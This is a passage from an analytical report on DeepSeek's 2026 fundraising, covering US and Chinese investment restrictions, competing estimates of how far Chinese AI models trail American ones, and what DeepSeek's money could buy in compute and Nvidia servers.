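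Some American money may still have reached DeepSeek. The rule exempts investments made under binding commitments from before January 2025, so a Chinese venture fund could be spending money that an American pension fund or university promised it before then. The published lists of DeepSeek's shareholders name the funds but not the funds' backers. Americans can also buy shares in Tencent, because the rule generally exempts publicly traded securities. The same exemption would let them buy DeepSeek's shares once it lists in Shanghai, if Chinese rules allow it.

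A Chinese background did not put off every American investor. In April 2025, three months after the rule took effect, the California venture capital firm Benchmark led a $75 million round in Manus, a start-up with Chinese founders. Manus makes AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks for a user, and built them largely on other companies' models. Foreign Investment Watch discussed the deal in an article on the Treasury's early enforcement of the rule. Under the current rule, a company that builds on someone else's model counts as a developer only if it designs or substantially modifies the model. Benchmark could therefore argue that Manus was not a developer. An investor in DeepSeek could not make the same argument, because DeepSeek designs its own models.

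### The law of December 2025

Congress wrote the programme into law on 18 December 2025, in the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act, or COINS Act. Until then, the rule had rested on an executive order, which a president can withdraw. The act added supercomputing and hypersonic weapons to the list of technologies and extended the restrictions to Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela under Nicolás Maduro. It also required the Treasury to look for deals that investors had failed to report.

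The act did not itself change the thresholds for AI. As Steptoe's *COINS Act Codifies and Expands Outbound Investment Rules* explains, the existing regulations stay in force until the Treasury replaces them, which it must do by 13 March 2027. Both of DeepSeek's rounds therefore took place under the 2025 rule.

Regulations that the Treasury proposed on 22 October 2026 would go further and ban covered investments in any Chinese company that develops any AI system, according to Holland & Knight's *No Quantum Of Solace* (2026). They would remove the compute thresholds, the tests of what a system is for, and the option of only giving notice. The Treasury's reason is that no single measure can now reliably identify advanced models. The proposal calls AI "super intelligence" because a presidential order in September required agencies to use that term, but it also covers ordinary systems.

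A company that extends the abilities of someone else's model would also count as a developer, so a deal like Benchmark's would be illegal. The Associated Press reports in *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments* (KSAT, 2026) that the rule would apply only to investments above $50,000. Holland & Knight point out that the $50,000 exemption covers only deals that require notice, so it would not help anyone investing in AI.

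The proposal is milder in one respect, because it contains no criminal penalties. It is unclear how much that matters, because National Law Review's *Revised Outbound Investment Rule Extends Coverage to Biotech and 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) describes the new regulations as a replacement for the old ones, while its *Treasury Proposes Expansion of the Outbound Investment Program* (2026) expects the two to exist side by side. The public has until 7 December to comment, and nothing changes until the Treasury issues a final rule.

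The proposed ban would still exempt shares traded on a stock exchange. National Law Review's *US Treasury's COINS Act Proposal Would Broaden AI Investment Prohibitions* (2026) concludes that it would fall most heavily on venture capital and other private investments made before a company lists. Americans could not invest when a young company most needs money and advice, but could buy in once it was established.

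### Beijing's own restrictions

Since the planning agency's instruction of late April 2026, American investors in Moonshot, StepFun and ByteDance have also needed clearance from Beijing. Moonshot was raising $1 billion at the time. According to Fortune, Meta's $2 billion deal to buy Manus, announced in 2025, prompted the instruction. The deal alarmed officials in Beijing, who then tightened their control over companies they considered strategically important.

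China loses more when an American buys a whole company than when one makes an ordinary investment. A venture capital firm that buys a minority stake leaves the engineers and software where they are, whereas a buyer of the whole company can move both. The US rule exempts an American who buys out every Chinese owner, provided that the business is no longer a Chinese AI developer afterwards. The US government wants to stop American money and expertise from strengthening Chinese companies, and a full takeover can instead bring a company's technology under American ownership.

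The two governments' restrictions work differently, though Fortune treats them as having roughly the same effect. The American rule is public and binds the investor, and a lawyer can apply its definitions to a particular deal. The Chinese instruction binds the company receiving the money and is known only from press reports. Whether it amounts to a ban depends on how often officials grant clearance.

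DeepSeek was not one of the three companies Fortune named. The instruction came after The Information's article of 17 April, so it cannot explain the hesitation predicted there, though DeepSeek's managers could easily have guessed what officials would think of an American shareholder. Beijing was still considering further steps in the summer. According to a headline in a Hoover Institution press list, the Financial Times reported on 21 July that officials were consulting companies on ways to stop the West from acquiring advanced Chinese technologies and "star start-ups".

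### Did the state have to fill a gap?

These restrictions would explain the Chinese state's investment in DeepSeek only if DeepSeek wanted foreign money that Americans could not or would not provide, private investors in China could not supply enough, and the state made up the difference.

There is little sign that DeepSeek wanted foreign money. The offers it is known to have refused came from Chinese firms, so the refusals show a dislike of outside investors in general. Liang dropped that objection in 2026, but no report has described him approaching an American fund since. The best evidence that he might have wanted one is his early worry that ties to Beijing would hurt DeepSeek abroad, a problem an American shareholder might have eased. But the terms he later set suggest that he cared more about keeping control than about his backers' nationality.

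The claim that private Chinese money was short is weaker. A company that cannot find enough investors usually has to lower its price or offer better terms. But DeepSeek's price rose several-fold between April and June, its investors accepted the lock-up, and demand pushed the second round far past its original target of 50 billion yuan.

The state's 2% of the first round was too small to fill any funding gap. State-owned investors put more into the second round, 28.5 billion yuan, but the remaining 77 billion was still well above the 50 billion DeepSeek first asked for. Some private investors may have joined because state-owned companies were doing so, in which case these figures understate the state's importance. Even so, DeepSeek could almost certainly have reached its original target without the state.

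The argument is more plausible for less famous companies. According to PitchBook figures reported by Fortune, investment in Chinese AI companies peaked at $23.3 billion in 2021 and has run at $10–11 billion a year since 2024. DeepSeek alone raised about twice that annual amount in 2026. A lesser-known start-up may well struggle to raise private money and have to choose between a state fund and no funding.

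Still, the American rule cannot have started this trend, because investment was already far below its peak in 2024, before the rule took effect, and state-linked investors had been joining more deals for years. PitchBook's analysts attribute the state's growing role to a decade of Chinese policy. The rule may have added to the shortage, but measuring its effect would require data on which American investors withdrew and what replaced them.

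### What the separation costs each side

US officials worry about the help that comes with American money as well as the money itself. When the Treasury completed the rule in 2024, Paul Rosen, the assistant secretary in charge, spoke of the "intangible benefits" of American investment, such as help with management and access to networks of investors and skilled staff (Capacity Media, *US Treasury Department restricts US investments in Chinese AI, chips*). This concern is why the rule covers convertible notes, which do not make the holder a shareholder until later. In the Federal Register, the Treasury noted one commenter's point that venture capital firms generally begin helping a company as soon as they hold such a note.

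DeepSeek would probably have gained less from an American investor's help than most start-ups. The investor could have introduced Liang to foreign customers or helped him recruit abroad, but Liang's terms left backers little room to influence management. The investor also could not have supplied the advanced Nvidia chips that US law keeps out of China. Tencent and China Mobile can offer the lab more because they have data centres and huge numbers of Chinese customers.

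For China, the greater loss is likely to fall on other young companies, which lose a source of funds and advice. Restrictions on foreign takeovers also remove one way for founders and early investors to cash out. Benchmark's round reportedly valued Manus at $500 million, and within a year Meta agreed to pay four times that. If founders expect Beijing to block such sales, some of the most ambitious may set up abroad from the start, which officials want to prevent.

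American investors missed a paper gain of about 42%, the rise in the share price between the first and second rounds, four months apart. If the Treasury bans investment in Chinese AI developers altogether, the US government will also lose the information it gets from notices of new AI deals. An investor who reports a deal today must give the Treasury the names of the Chinese company's managers, an account of its AI work, and whatever is known about its customers. The Treasury received only about 100 such notices across all technologies in the rule's first 21 months.

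## How far DeepSeek trails OpenAI and Anthropic

If Liang enlarged the first round so that DeepSeek could match Anthropic's Mythos, the size of the task depends on how far behind DeepSeek was when the money arrived. Estimates from 2026 range from two to 18 months, but they are based on different tests and models, and some of the best-known figures do not measure time.

### What "catching up" can mean

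A Chinese lab's lag is how many months after a US model its own model reaches the same level of ability. The score gap is the difference between the best American and Chinese results on one test on one day. Catching up means that either number shrinks, but the score gap can shrink while the lag stays the same or grows.

Suppose the best US model scores 40 out of 100 on a test in January 2025, 60 in July 2025, 70 in January 2026 and 75 in July 2026. A Chinese lab reaches each score exactly six months later.

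| Date | Best US score | Chinese score | Score gap | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 60 | 40 | 20 | 6 months |
| January 2026 | 70 | 60 | 10 | 6 months |
| July 2026 | 75 | 70 | 5 | 6 months |

The gap in scores falls by three-quarters in a year, although the Chinese lab's time lag does not shrink. The gap narrows because US scores rise more slowly once only the hardest questions are left. If the Chinese model had scored 68 instead of 70 in July 2026, the gap would still have fallen, from 10 points to 7, but the lag would have grown to just over seven months.

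By one measure, DeepSeek's R1 drew level with proprietary models. Mozilla, the non-profit behind Firefox and an advocate of open models, tracks the average score gap between proprietary and open-weight models. Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* reports that Mozilla found a gap of 8 percentage points in January 2024, almost none in February 2025, just after R1's release, and 3.3 points in mid-2026.

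DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind proprietary models by the measure used in Raschka (2026). *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* counts the days between the release of a model's weights and the first day on which a publicly available proprietary model had the same score or better. For R1, that first day was 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released a preview of o1, its first reasoning model. Two later models from the Beijing lab Moonshot, Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, were 95 and 64 days behind.

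The lag also depends on when it is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November 2026. By 3 December no better open-weight model had appeared, so the lag had grown to 93 days.

### The US government's eight months

The most detailed measurement of a DeepSeek model comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's office for testing AI. CAISI (2026) published its evaluation of V4 Pro on 1 May, before the first funding round closed. In that evaluation, V4 Pro performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, which had come out about eight months earlier. In DeepSeek's own tests, V4 Pro had appeared level with GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which were about two months old.

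CAISI used nine tests in five fields. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved. GPT-5.5 was the strongest US model in the comparison.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles) | 71 | 46 | 32 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 78 | 60 | 44 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing real software) | 81 | 79 | 74 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 79 | 63 | 46 |
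| FrontierScience (science problems) | 79 | 72 | 74 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 96 | 91 | 90 |
| Three school mathematics contests | 96–100 | 92–95 | 96–97 |

To combine these results CAISI used item response theory, a method from educational testing. A plain average would count an easy question as much as a hard one. Item response theory instead estimates the difficulty of every question and the ability of every model together, from the record of which models solved which questions. In the simple version that CAISI chose, a model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

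p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model therefore has an even chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI converted the abilities to an Elo scale, like the one used to rate chess players, on which a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. That 460-point lead gives GPT-5.5 about 14 times V4 Pro's odds of success, so it should solve about 93% of the tasks that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving. Opus 4.6, which scored 999, should solve 76% of them.

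CAISI then used 16 tests in all to plot the performance of 35 models by release date. It drew one trend line through the best American models and another through the best Chinese ones. The American line is roughly eight months ahead.

One objection to the formula is that it gives each model a single ability, although V4 Pro's results varied widely by subject. It beat Opus 4.6 in all three mathematics contests but trailed it by 16 or 17 points on PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. The total therefore depends on how the subjects are weighted. CAISI counted the five fields equally, and hacking and abstract puzzles had one test each, so half the weight fell on CTF-Archive, ARC-AGI-2 and PortBench, V4 Pro's three worst tests. A total based mainly on mathematics and science would show a much shorter lag. CAISI also estimated the CTF-Archive score from a subset of the tasks.

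Another objection is that outsiders cannot check PortBench, which CAISI wrote and keeps private. CAISI is also part of the Commerce Department, which administers the export controls on chips and so has a stake in how well Chinese labs appear to be doing. But CAISI committed to its set of tests before it saw the results. It also reproduced the score DeepSeek reported on GPQA-Diamond, so it probably set up the model correctly.

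A later evaluation gives a better idea of how uncertain the eight-month estimate is. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a model released on 16 June by Z.ai, a Beijing lab formerly called Zhipu. CAISI judged it similar to GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, which puts it six months behind. But GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro scored about the same on PortBench (42% and 44%) and SWE-Bench Verified (75% and 74%), and GLM-5.2 was visibly ahead only in hacking (39% to 32%). CAISI had changed some of the tests between the evaluations, but it matched these two similar models to OpenAI models released about four months apart. V4 Pro was very probably more than half a year behind the best public US models in spring 2026, but the eight-month estimate is less certain.

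### From 3% to 45% in one month

In early October 2026, newspapers reported that China had almost closed the gap with the US, based on figures from Bloomberg Intelligence, Bloomberg's research arm, which follows a public ranking called LiveBench. According to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026), DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, released in September, scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model scored 83.4. The gap was just under 3%, down from about 9% in May. V4.1 Flash ranked sixth in the world, and three of the top 15 models were Chinese.

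China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) cited this alongside Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, which put the best US model only 2.7% ahead in March and called the gap "effectively closed". Both figures measure differences in scores, not how many months DeepSeek would need to catch up.

On 27 October Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models, introduced a new version of its Intelligence Index. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 32, 45% below the leader, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 58. On FrontierCode, which tests whether a program's maintainers would accept a model's changes to it, V4.1 Flash scored 28% and Opus 5.5 scored 46%. On Terminal-Bench-Science, which tests models on whole research tasks, V4.1 Flash scored 13% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 63%.

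Artificial Analysis's measured gap between the best open-weight model and the overall leader widened from 3 points to 12 when the company changed its tests, though DeepSeek's model had not become worse in those three weeks. Part of the increase is arithmetic, because dropping questions that both models can solve widens the percentage gap between them. In its physics test, CritPt, the company dropped 30 of the 70 questions because seven leading models had solved them in every attempt. On the remaining 40, GPT-6 Astra scored 72% and Kimi K3.1 Pro 45%. If Kimi could also solve the 30 easier questions, restoring them would raise the scores to 84% and 69% and shrink the gap from 27 points to 15 without any change in either model.

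Older comparisons show the same effect. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, scored DeepSeek's V3 at 94.1 and OpenAI's GPT-4o at 95.5 on tests suited to models of that generation. V3 had nearly caught up with GPT-4o, but GPT-4o was seven months old when V3 came out, and OpenAI had already shown its newer o1 model.

Another reason percentages are a poor guide is that they depend on how the scale is built. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that Claude Fable 5.2 led the Intelligence Index in November with 65, while the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, which is 28% lower. On the Progress Index, which Artificial Analysis built for comparisons over time and which Raschka used, the same two models score 368 and 337, a difference of 8%. A lag in days means the same thing on either scale, although its size still depends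 on the tests.

### Other estimates of the lag

Epoch AI's *Open models lag closed models by 4 months* (2026) uses an index that combines many tests. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch took the best open-weight model available and looked for the last date on which the world's best model was not significantly better. This method counts the lag only from when the leader is ahead by more than the margin of error, so the lag is shorter than it would be if any lead counted. An earlier Epoch estimate using the same index was three months.

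Mozilla based its own estimate on data from METR, a research non-profit that rates models by how long a human expert would need for the tasks they can complete half the time. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, the best proprietary models could handle tasks of 8 to 12 hours. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) applied nearly the same definition as Raschka to an earlier version of the Intelligence Index. Barry's separate estimate for Epoch, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, covers only hacking and computer security, but Tom's Hardware later repeated the figure as if it described intelligence in general. *How far behind are open models?*, an online analysis of 17 tests, separates the public tests from the private ones.

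| Estimate | Models | What the tests cover | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five fields | 8 months |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 | General ability | 6 months |
| yaroslavvb, June | GLM-5.2 | General ability | 3.4 months |
| Epoch AI, January–May | Best open-weight model | General ability | 4 months |
| Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware, September | Best open-weight models | Length of task | 4.4 months |
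| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Hacking and security | 6–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Open-weight models | Nine public tests | 4–6 months |
| The same | Open-weight models | Eight private tests | 8–10 months |
| Raschka, November | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General ability | 64 days |

GLM-5.2 appears twice, with a lag of six months in one row and 3.4 months in the other. Since the model is the same, the difference must come from the tests and how they were combined. Most of the other rows also differ in which model was measured, because they track whichever open-weight model was best at the time, which was often not DeepSeek's.

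The choice of American model for comparison can matter just as much. One reader commenting on *How far behind are open models?* calculated that V4 Pro was five months behind if its results on one test were treated as equal to those of Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, but eight or nine months behind if it was matched with two slightly weaker US models. The reply was that both readings sounded right and that some of the thresholds were judgement calls.

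### Private tests, tools and effort

Lags tend to be longer on private tests. This pattern held across the 17 tests in the online analysis, and CAISI found a lag of eight months, while the tests DeepSeek chose implied two. The gap also widened when Artificial Analysis introduced a new index, with 60% of it moved to tests with private questions or answers.

The usual explanation is that labs tune their models to public tests. The questions, and often the answers, circulate online and can end up in a model's training data. A lab can also train on similar problems, which isn't cheating in the ordinary sense, or publish only the tests on which its model did well. V4 Pro's programming results fit this explanation. It trailed GPT-5.5 by 7 points on the public test SWE-Bench Verified and by 34 on PortBench, a private test.

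But American labs can train on public tests too, so tuning explains a difference between countries only if Chinese labs do more of it or gain more from it. Private tests also tend to be newer, and many involve long tasks in which a model must plan, run programs and correct its own mistakes. V4 Pro solved less than half as much of CTF-Archive as GPT-5.5 did, even though CAISI describes that test as public. Difficulty with long tasks therefore probably explains part of the gap, but nobody has measured how much is due to tuning.

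Evaluators also differ in the tools and instructions they give a model. A model can solve more problems if it can run code or search files than if it must answer straight away, and it usually does best with the tools and instructions its maker designed for it. CAISI gave every model the same basic agent software and the same token budget. That is fair in one sense, but it may hold back a model that needs more tokens to reach the same answer. CAISI thinks such choices explain why its SWE-Bench scores are lower than those others report. Prompt wording also affects results. Z.ai's recommended prompt raised mathematics scores by 5–10%.

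Effort, the amount of computation a model may use before it answers, can matter more than any of this. Artificial Analysis found that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 at its maximum setting and 35 at its lowest, where it cost about a tenth as much per task. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 32 at its own maximum, which is 26 points behind Opus at its maximum but only 3 points behind Opus at its lowest.

### Liang's own estimate

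The longest estimate of DeepSeek's lag on record is attributed to its founder. Zhang's *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources* reports that the leaked minutes put the lab 12 to 18 months behind the leading US companies and give a target of three to six months. Any single number in the minutes may be wrong, but this range is not outlandish. The Interconnects newsletter essay *What comes next with open models* says open models have always been 6 to 18 months behind.

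If the figure is accurate, Liang may have been thinking of models that the public could not use. CAISI's eight months and Raschka's 64 days both count from the date an American company released a model, but the lab may have had that model, or a better one, months earlier. When Liang met the investors in May, Anthropic had shown Mythos but not released it generally. A test in CAISI's July report gives some idea of the difference. On turning a known software flaw into a working attack, the Mythos preview scored 57, GPT-5.5 41 and GLM-5.2 21.

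Liang may also have been estimating when DeepSeek will have a model as good as today's best American one, which an investor would rather know than what CAISI measured, how long ago the Americans had a model as good as V4 Pro. The two figures match only if DeepSeek improves from V4 Pro's level to that of today's best American model as fast as the Americans did. If Liang expected DeepSeek to be slower, his figure would be longer than CAISI's without contradicting it.

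His motives are unclear. A founder seldom gains by telling investors that his company is further behind than outsiders think, which makes the admission more believable. But he was raising money to buy compute, and a long lag would have helped him argue that he needed it.

Zhang Yaqin, the founding dean of an AI institute at Tsinghua University, told China Daily that China had been two to three years behind before DeepSeek emerged and was now two to three months behind. His current estimate is close to Raschka's figure for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Zhang Yaqin was speaking of China's best models and Liang of DeepSeek, which may explain part of the difference between their estimates, but two months and 18 months are too far apart for it to explain all of it.

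### DeepSeek among the Chinese labs

DeepSeek was not clearly China's best lab even before it raised money. On 30 April 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) gave DeepSeek's V4 Pro 52 on the version of the Intelligence Index then in use, behind Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and a model from the phone maker Xiaomi, which both scored 54. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 led with 60. A day later, CAISI called V4 Pro the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, which is a narrower claim than calling it the best in China.

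Other Chinese labs then overtook DeepSeek. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model in the world when it came out in June, according to CAISI. Kimi K3 reached third place worldwide in July but fell to ninth by mid-September as American companies released new models, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). DeepSeek regained the lead among Chinese models on LiveBench in September with V4.1 Flash. By the end of October, Kimi K3.1 Pro had 46 points on the new Intelligence Index, while V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3 each had 32.

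That comparison is a little unfair to DeepSeek, because Flash is its name for the smaller and cheaper models in a series. V4.1 Flash also did better on FrontierCode than any other open-weight model, including Moonshot's Kimi. Still, DeepSeek is only one of three or four strong Chinese labs, and it is probably behind Moonshot in general ability.

News about "China" in the AI race often has little to do with DeepSeek's financing. Bloomberg Intelligence found that the gap between Chinese and US models on LiveBench fell from 9% in May to 6% in June. ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) credits the fall to Z.ai's GLM-5.2. Z.ai had raised its money by listing in Hong Kong in January, so this part of the narrowing would have happened without any share sale by DeepSeek.

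### Before and after the money

Benchmark results from before and after the first round don't show whether DeepSeek moved closer to the leading American labs. On the Intelligence Index, its best model was 8 points behind the leader in April and 26 behind in October, but the index's tests changed in between. On LiveBench, the gap between the best Chinese and American models fell from 9% in May to 3% in October. A DeepSeek model narrowed the gap to 3%, but the May figure is for whichever Chinese lab was ahead at the time, which may not have been DeepSeek.

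Forecasts disagree too. Mozilla calculated that the length of tasks open-weight models can handle was doubling every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for proprietary models. If that continued, open models would catch up in about a year. Two months after reporting Mozilla's calculation, Tom's Hardware expected the lag to grow to as much as nine months. Qian, a researcher at the institute GovAI, found no sign of convergence in general ability, and points out in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that evaluations have consistently put Chinese models months behind over the past year, while commentators kept describing them as catching up.

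Even a clear change in DeepSeek's position would be weak evidence of the funding's effect so far. The first round closed in mid-June, and V4.1 Flash came out in September. To train that model on chips bought with the new money, DeepSeek would have had to order and install the chips, then train and test the model, all within three months. According to the leaked minutes, most of the lab's hardware had arrived in the two months before the May meeting, so V4.1 Flash may well have used chips that DeepSeek already had. The second round closed in October, after the model's release.

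Money can have a faster effect by helping to retain staff. A researcher who stayed in June because the stock options finally had a price may have improved V4.1 Flash, but test scores cannot show whether this happened.

CAISI, or someone using a similar method, could make a fairer comparison by running the same tests on V4 Pro, DeepSeek's next flagship, and models from Moonshot and Z.ai. If DeepSeek's lag shrank much more than theirs, the financing would be one plausible cause. The change would need to be large, because CAISI's estimates for V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 differ by two months even though they score almost the same on most of the tests they share.

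## Whether the money can close the gap

The argument that financing will let DeepSeek catch up depends on three claims: a shortage of resources causes the lag, DeepSeek has raised enough to end the shortage, and money can buy what is missing. The third claim is the weakest, because US rules limit what a Chinese lab can buy, however much money it has.

### Is compute the cause?

According to Zhang's account of the leaked minutes, Liang told investors in May that every difference between Chinese and American labs in talent, models and applications came down to computing power. He said DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 Nvidia H-series chips, the family that includes the H100, and had achieved results comparable to those of the leading American companies with about a twentieth of their compute. He also said that the largest models had some 800 billion active parameters, roughly ten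 times as many as China's best, and that DeepSeek could not afford to train one that size even if it spent all its new funding on compute.

The ratio of one to 20 is believable and may even understate the gap. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. At an assumed price of $2 an hour for the equivalent of one H100, that would pay for about a million of them running continuously over those six months, 50 times DeepSeek's reported stock.

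The claim about the 800-billion-parameter model is harder to accept as it stands. American labs do not publish their parameter counts, so the number is somebody's estimate. Training such a model on the 33 trillion tokens that DeepSeek used for V4-Pro would take:

6 × 800 billion × 33 trillion ≈ 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations

An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a well-run training job achieves perhaps 40% of that. At that rate, 20,000 H100s would need about 230 days. They could repeat V4-Pro's pre-training in two weeks.

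Liang may have been thinking of much more than one training run. A bigger model usually needs more data, and a lab also needs compute for experiments, post-training and serving customers. According to The Low Down, an investor at the meeting said that even American labs can train an 800-billion-parameter model but struggle to serve it because running it costs so much. The chips might also be weaker than H100s. The same job would take more than four years on H20s, the slowed-down chips in the same series that Nvidia made for China.

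Compute therefore explains a large part of the gap, but Liang's "all" is an overstatement. He told the same investors that OpenAI and Anthropic were ahead in high-quality data partly because they had started earlier.

### DeepSeek's money beside its rivals'

DeepSeek's two rounds raised 156.5 billion yuan, or about $23 billion at the exchange rate in *DeepSeek wrapping up $15 billion fundraising to fuel AI race*, an October Reuters report in The Standard.

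Anthropic raised $65 billion in a single round in May, almost nine times DeepSeek's first round, as The Standard reported in June. It listed on Nasdaq in November. Anthropic (2026) put its own proceeds from the offering at $91.6 billion before fees, and it sold another $26 billion of shares to seven technology companies, including Nvidia, Google and the investment arm of the chipmaker TSMC.

OpenAI raised $122 billion in March, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026). Another round in November reached $15 billion, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*, which cites CNBC.

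| Company | Financing in 2026 | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | First and second rounds | 23 |
| Anthropic | Private round, May | 65 |
| Anthropic | Listing and share sale to partners, November | 118 |
| OpenAI | Private round, March | 122 |
| OpenAI | Private round, November | 15 |

When DeepSeek's second round closed, Bloomberg wrote in a report carried by The Business Times that the imbalance was beginning to moderate. That was fair in October, when DeepSeek's two rounds came to more than a third of what Anthropic had raised since May, but after Anthropic's listing a month later, the share fell to about an eighth.

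Money raised is a crude measure of what a lab can do, and DeepSeek looks better off when its funding is compared with Anthropic's past spending. Anthropic spent at least $5.93 billion on computing for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026, by Tom's Hardware's estimate. DeepSeek has raised $23 billion, nearly four times as much. Anthropic previewed Mythos during those six months. It must have paid for some of the work earlier, but it was spending much less then (at least $1.2 billion on the same purposes in the first half of 2025). At American prices, DeepSeek's $23 billion might well pay for a model as good as the one that reportedly alarmed Liang.

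But by the time DeepSeek trains it, Anthropic will have moved on. Its amended listing documents show $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing and running to 2045, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Of this, $70.7 billion falls due in the 12 months after September 2026. All the money DeepSeek raised would cover four months of those payments.

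Anthropic can also replenish its funds from sales. It took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent only $2.4 billion of that on serving customers. DeepSeek's revenue for the first seven months of the year was about $71 million. OpenAI is in a weaker position than Anthropic. It had about $10 billion of revenue in the third quarter, but its adjusted operating losses were $10.1 billion in the second quarter and $10.9 billion in the third, nearly as much in total as DeepSeek raised in two rounds.

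Losses like these are one reason to doubt that American spending will grow as planned. OpenAI wanted to raise at least $30 billion in its November round but lowered the target amid worries about whether investment in AI infrastructure can be sustained, according to Nairametrics. If American investors put in less, DeepSeek's $23 billion will be larger relative to what its American rivals can spend.

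### What $23 billion would build

The industry measures data centres by the electricity they can use. One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. According to the investment company InterCapital, Anthropic promised in April 2026 to spend more than $100 billion with Amazon over ten years for up to 5 gigawatts of capacity. That comes to at least $20 billion per gigawatt, so DeepSeek's money would rent a little under 1.2 gigawatts for a decade on the same terms.

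This estimate is generous to DeepSeek because the price is for Amazon's own chips and is spread over ten years, and Anthropic may receive less than the full 5 gigawatts. DeepSeek's money would buy less capacity if it were spent on Nvidia's equipment outright. A server with eight B300 chips cost about $550,000 in the United States in April and draws about 14 kilowatts. DeepSeek's $23 billion would buy about 42,600 of these servers, which would draw 0.6 gigawatts, and would leave nothing for buildings, cooling or power lines.

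American labs are arranging several times as much. Besides the Amazon deal, Anthropic is to receive about 3.5 gigawatts of Google's chips between 2027 and 2031. Oracle and OpenAI plan another 4.5 gigawatts of data centres in the United States, according to UA.News' *Oracle says OpenAI contract is fully funded*. Anthropic also pays $1.25 billion a month to use two of SpaceX's computing clusters. DeepSeek's two funding rounds together would cover those payments for less than 19 months.

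### How DeepSeek plans to spend it

DeepSeek has published no budget. In July the Financial Times reported that the second round would pay for the lab's own data centres and chips, and that DeepSeek was designing an inference chip, according to The Decoder's *DeepSeek needs more cash*. A Shanghai newspaper quoted in Global Times' *DeepSeek plans to raise $15b in new funding round* listed model training, computing infrastructure and recruitment as uses for the money. DeepSeek also agreed to lead a round worth tens of millions of dollars for the robotics start-up Winverse AI, according to The Standard's *DeepSeek doubles funding round to 100bn yuan as valuation holds steady*, but that sum is trivial compared with the rest.

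The most specific plan is for a data centre in Inner Mongolia. DeepSeek wants to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips there, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Mint's *China's Nvidia alternative?*. Outlook Business' *DeepSeek Bets On 160,000 Huawei Chips To Power AI Push* reports that these chips are only part of the company's planned gigawatt-scale construction in the region.

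Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* puts the peak speed of each of the Huawei chips at 10¹⁵ operations a second on 8-bit numbers. By this measure, 160,000 of the chips would equal about 80,000 H100s, four times DeepSeek's reported stock. But Huawei can make only a few hundred thousand of these chips this year and has other customers, so delivery could take more than a year.

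DeepSeek plans to run its models on the Huawei chips and continue training them on Nvidia chips. The new data centre could still help with training by freeing Nvidia chips now used to answer customers' questions. But for a much larger training run, DeepSeek would need more Nvidia chips, which are the hardest thing for it to buy.

### What an Nvidia server costs in China

Export controls make the advanced chips that still reach China expensive. Traders there were selling a B300 server for about 4 million yuan in late 2025 and about 7 million in April 2026, according to *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China*, a Reuters report in The Standard. US authorities prosecuted a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro in March, and the crackdown on smuggling cut supply as demand was rising. Thubron's *Nvidia's banned AI servers are selling for $1.1 million* cites a later Financial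 Times report of prices above 8 million yuan.

In November a Washington Post correspondent asked for Blackwell chips, which include the B300, at an electronics market in Shenzhen. Sellers quoted $3 million to $3.4 million for a B300 server, according to Tom's Hardware's *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*.

The table shows how many servers DeepSeek could buy if it spent the whole 156.5 billion yuan on them.

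| Place and time | Price of one B300 server | Servers |
|---|---|---|
| United States, April 2026 | $550,000 | 42,600 |
| China, late 2025 | 4 million yuan | 39,100 |
| China, April 2026 | 7 million yuan | 22,400 |
| China, after April 2026 | over 8 million yuan | under 19,600 |
| China, November 2026 | $3–3.4 million | 6,900–7,800 |

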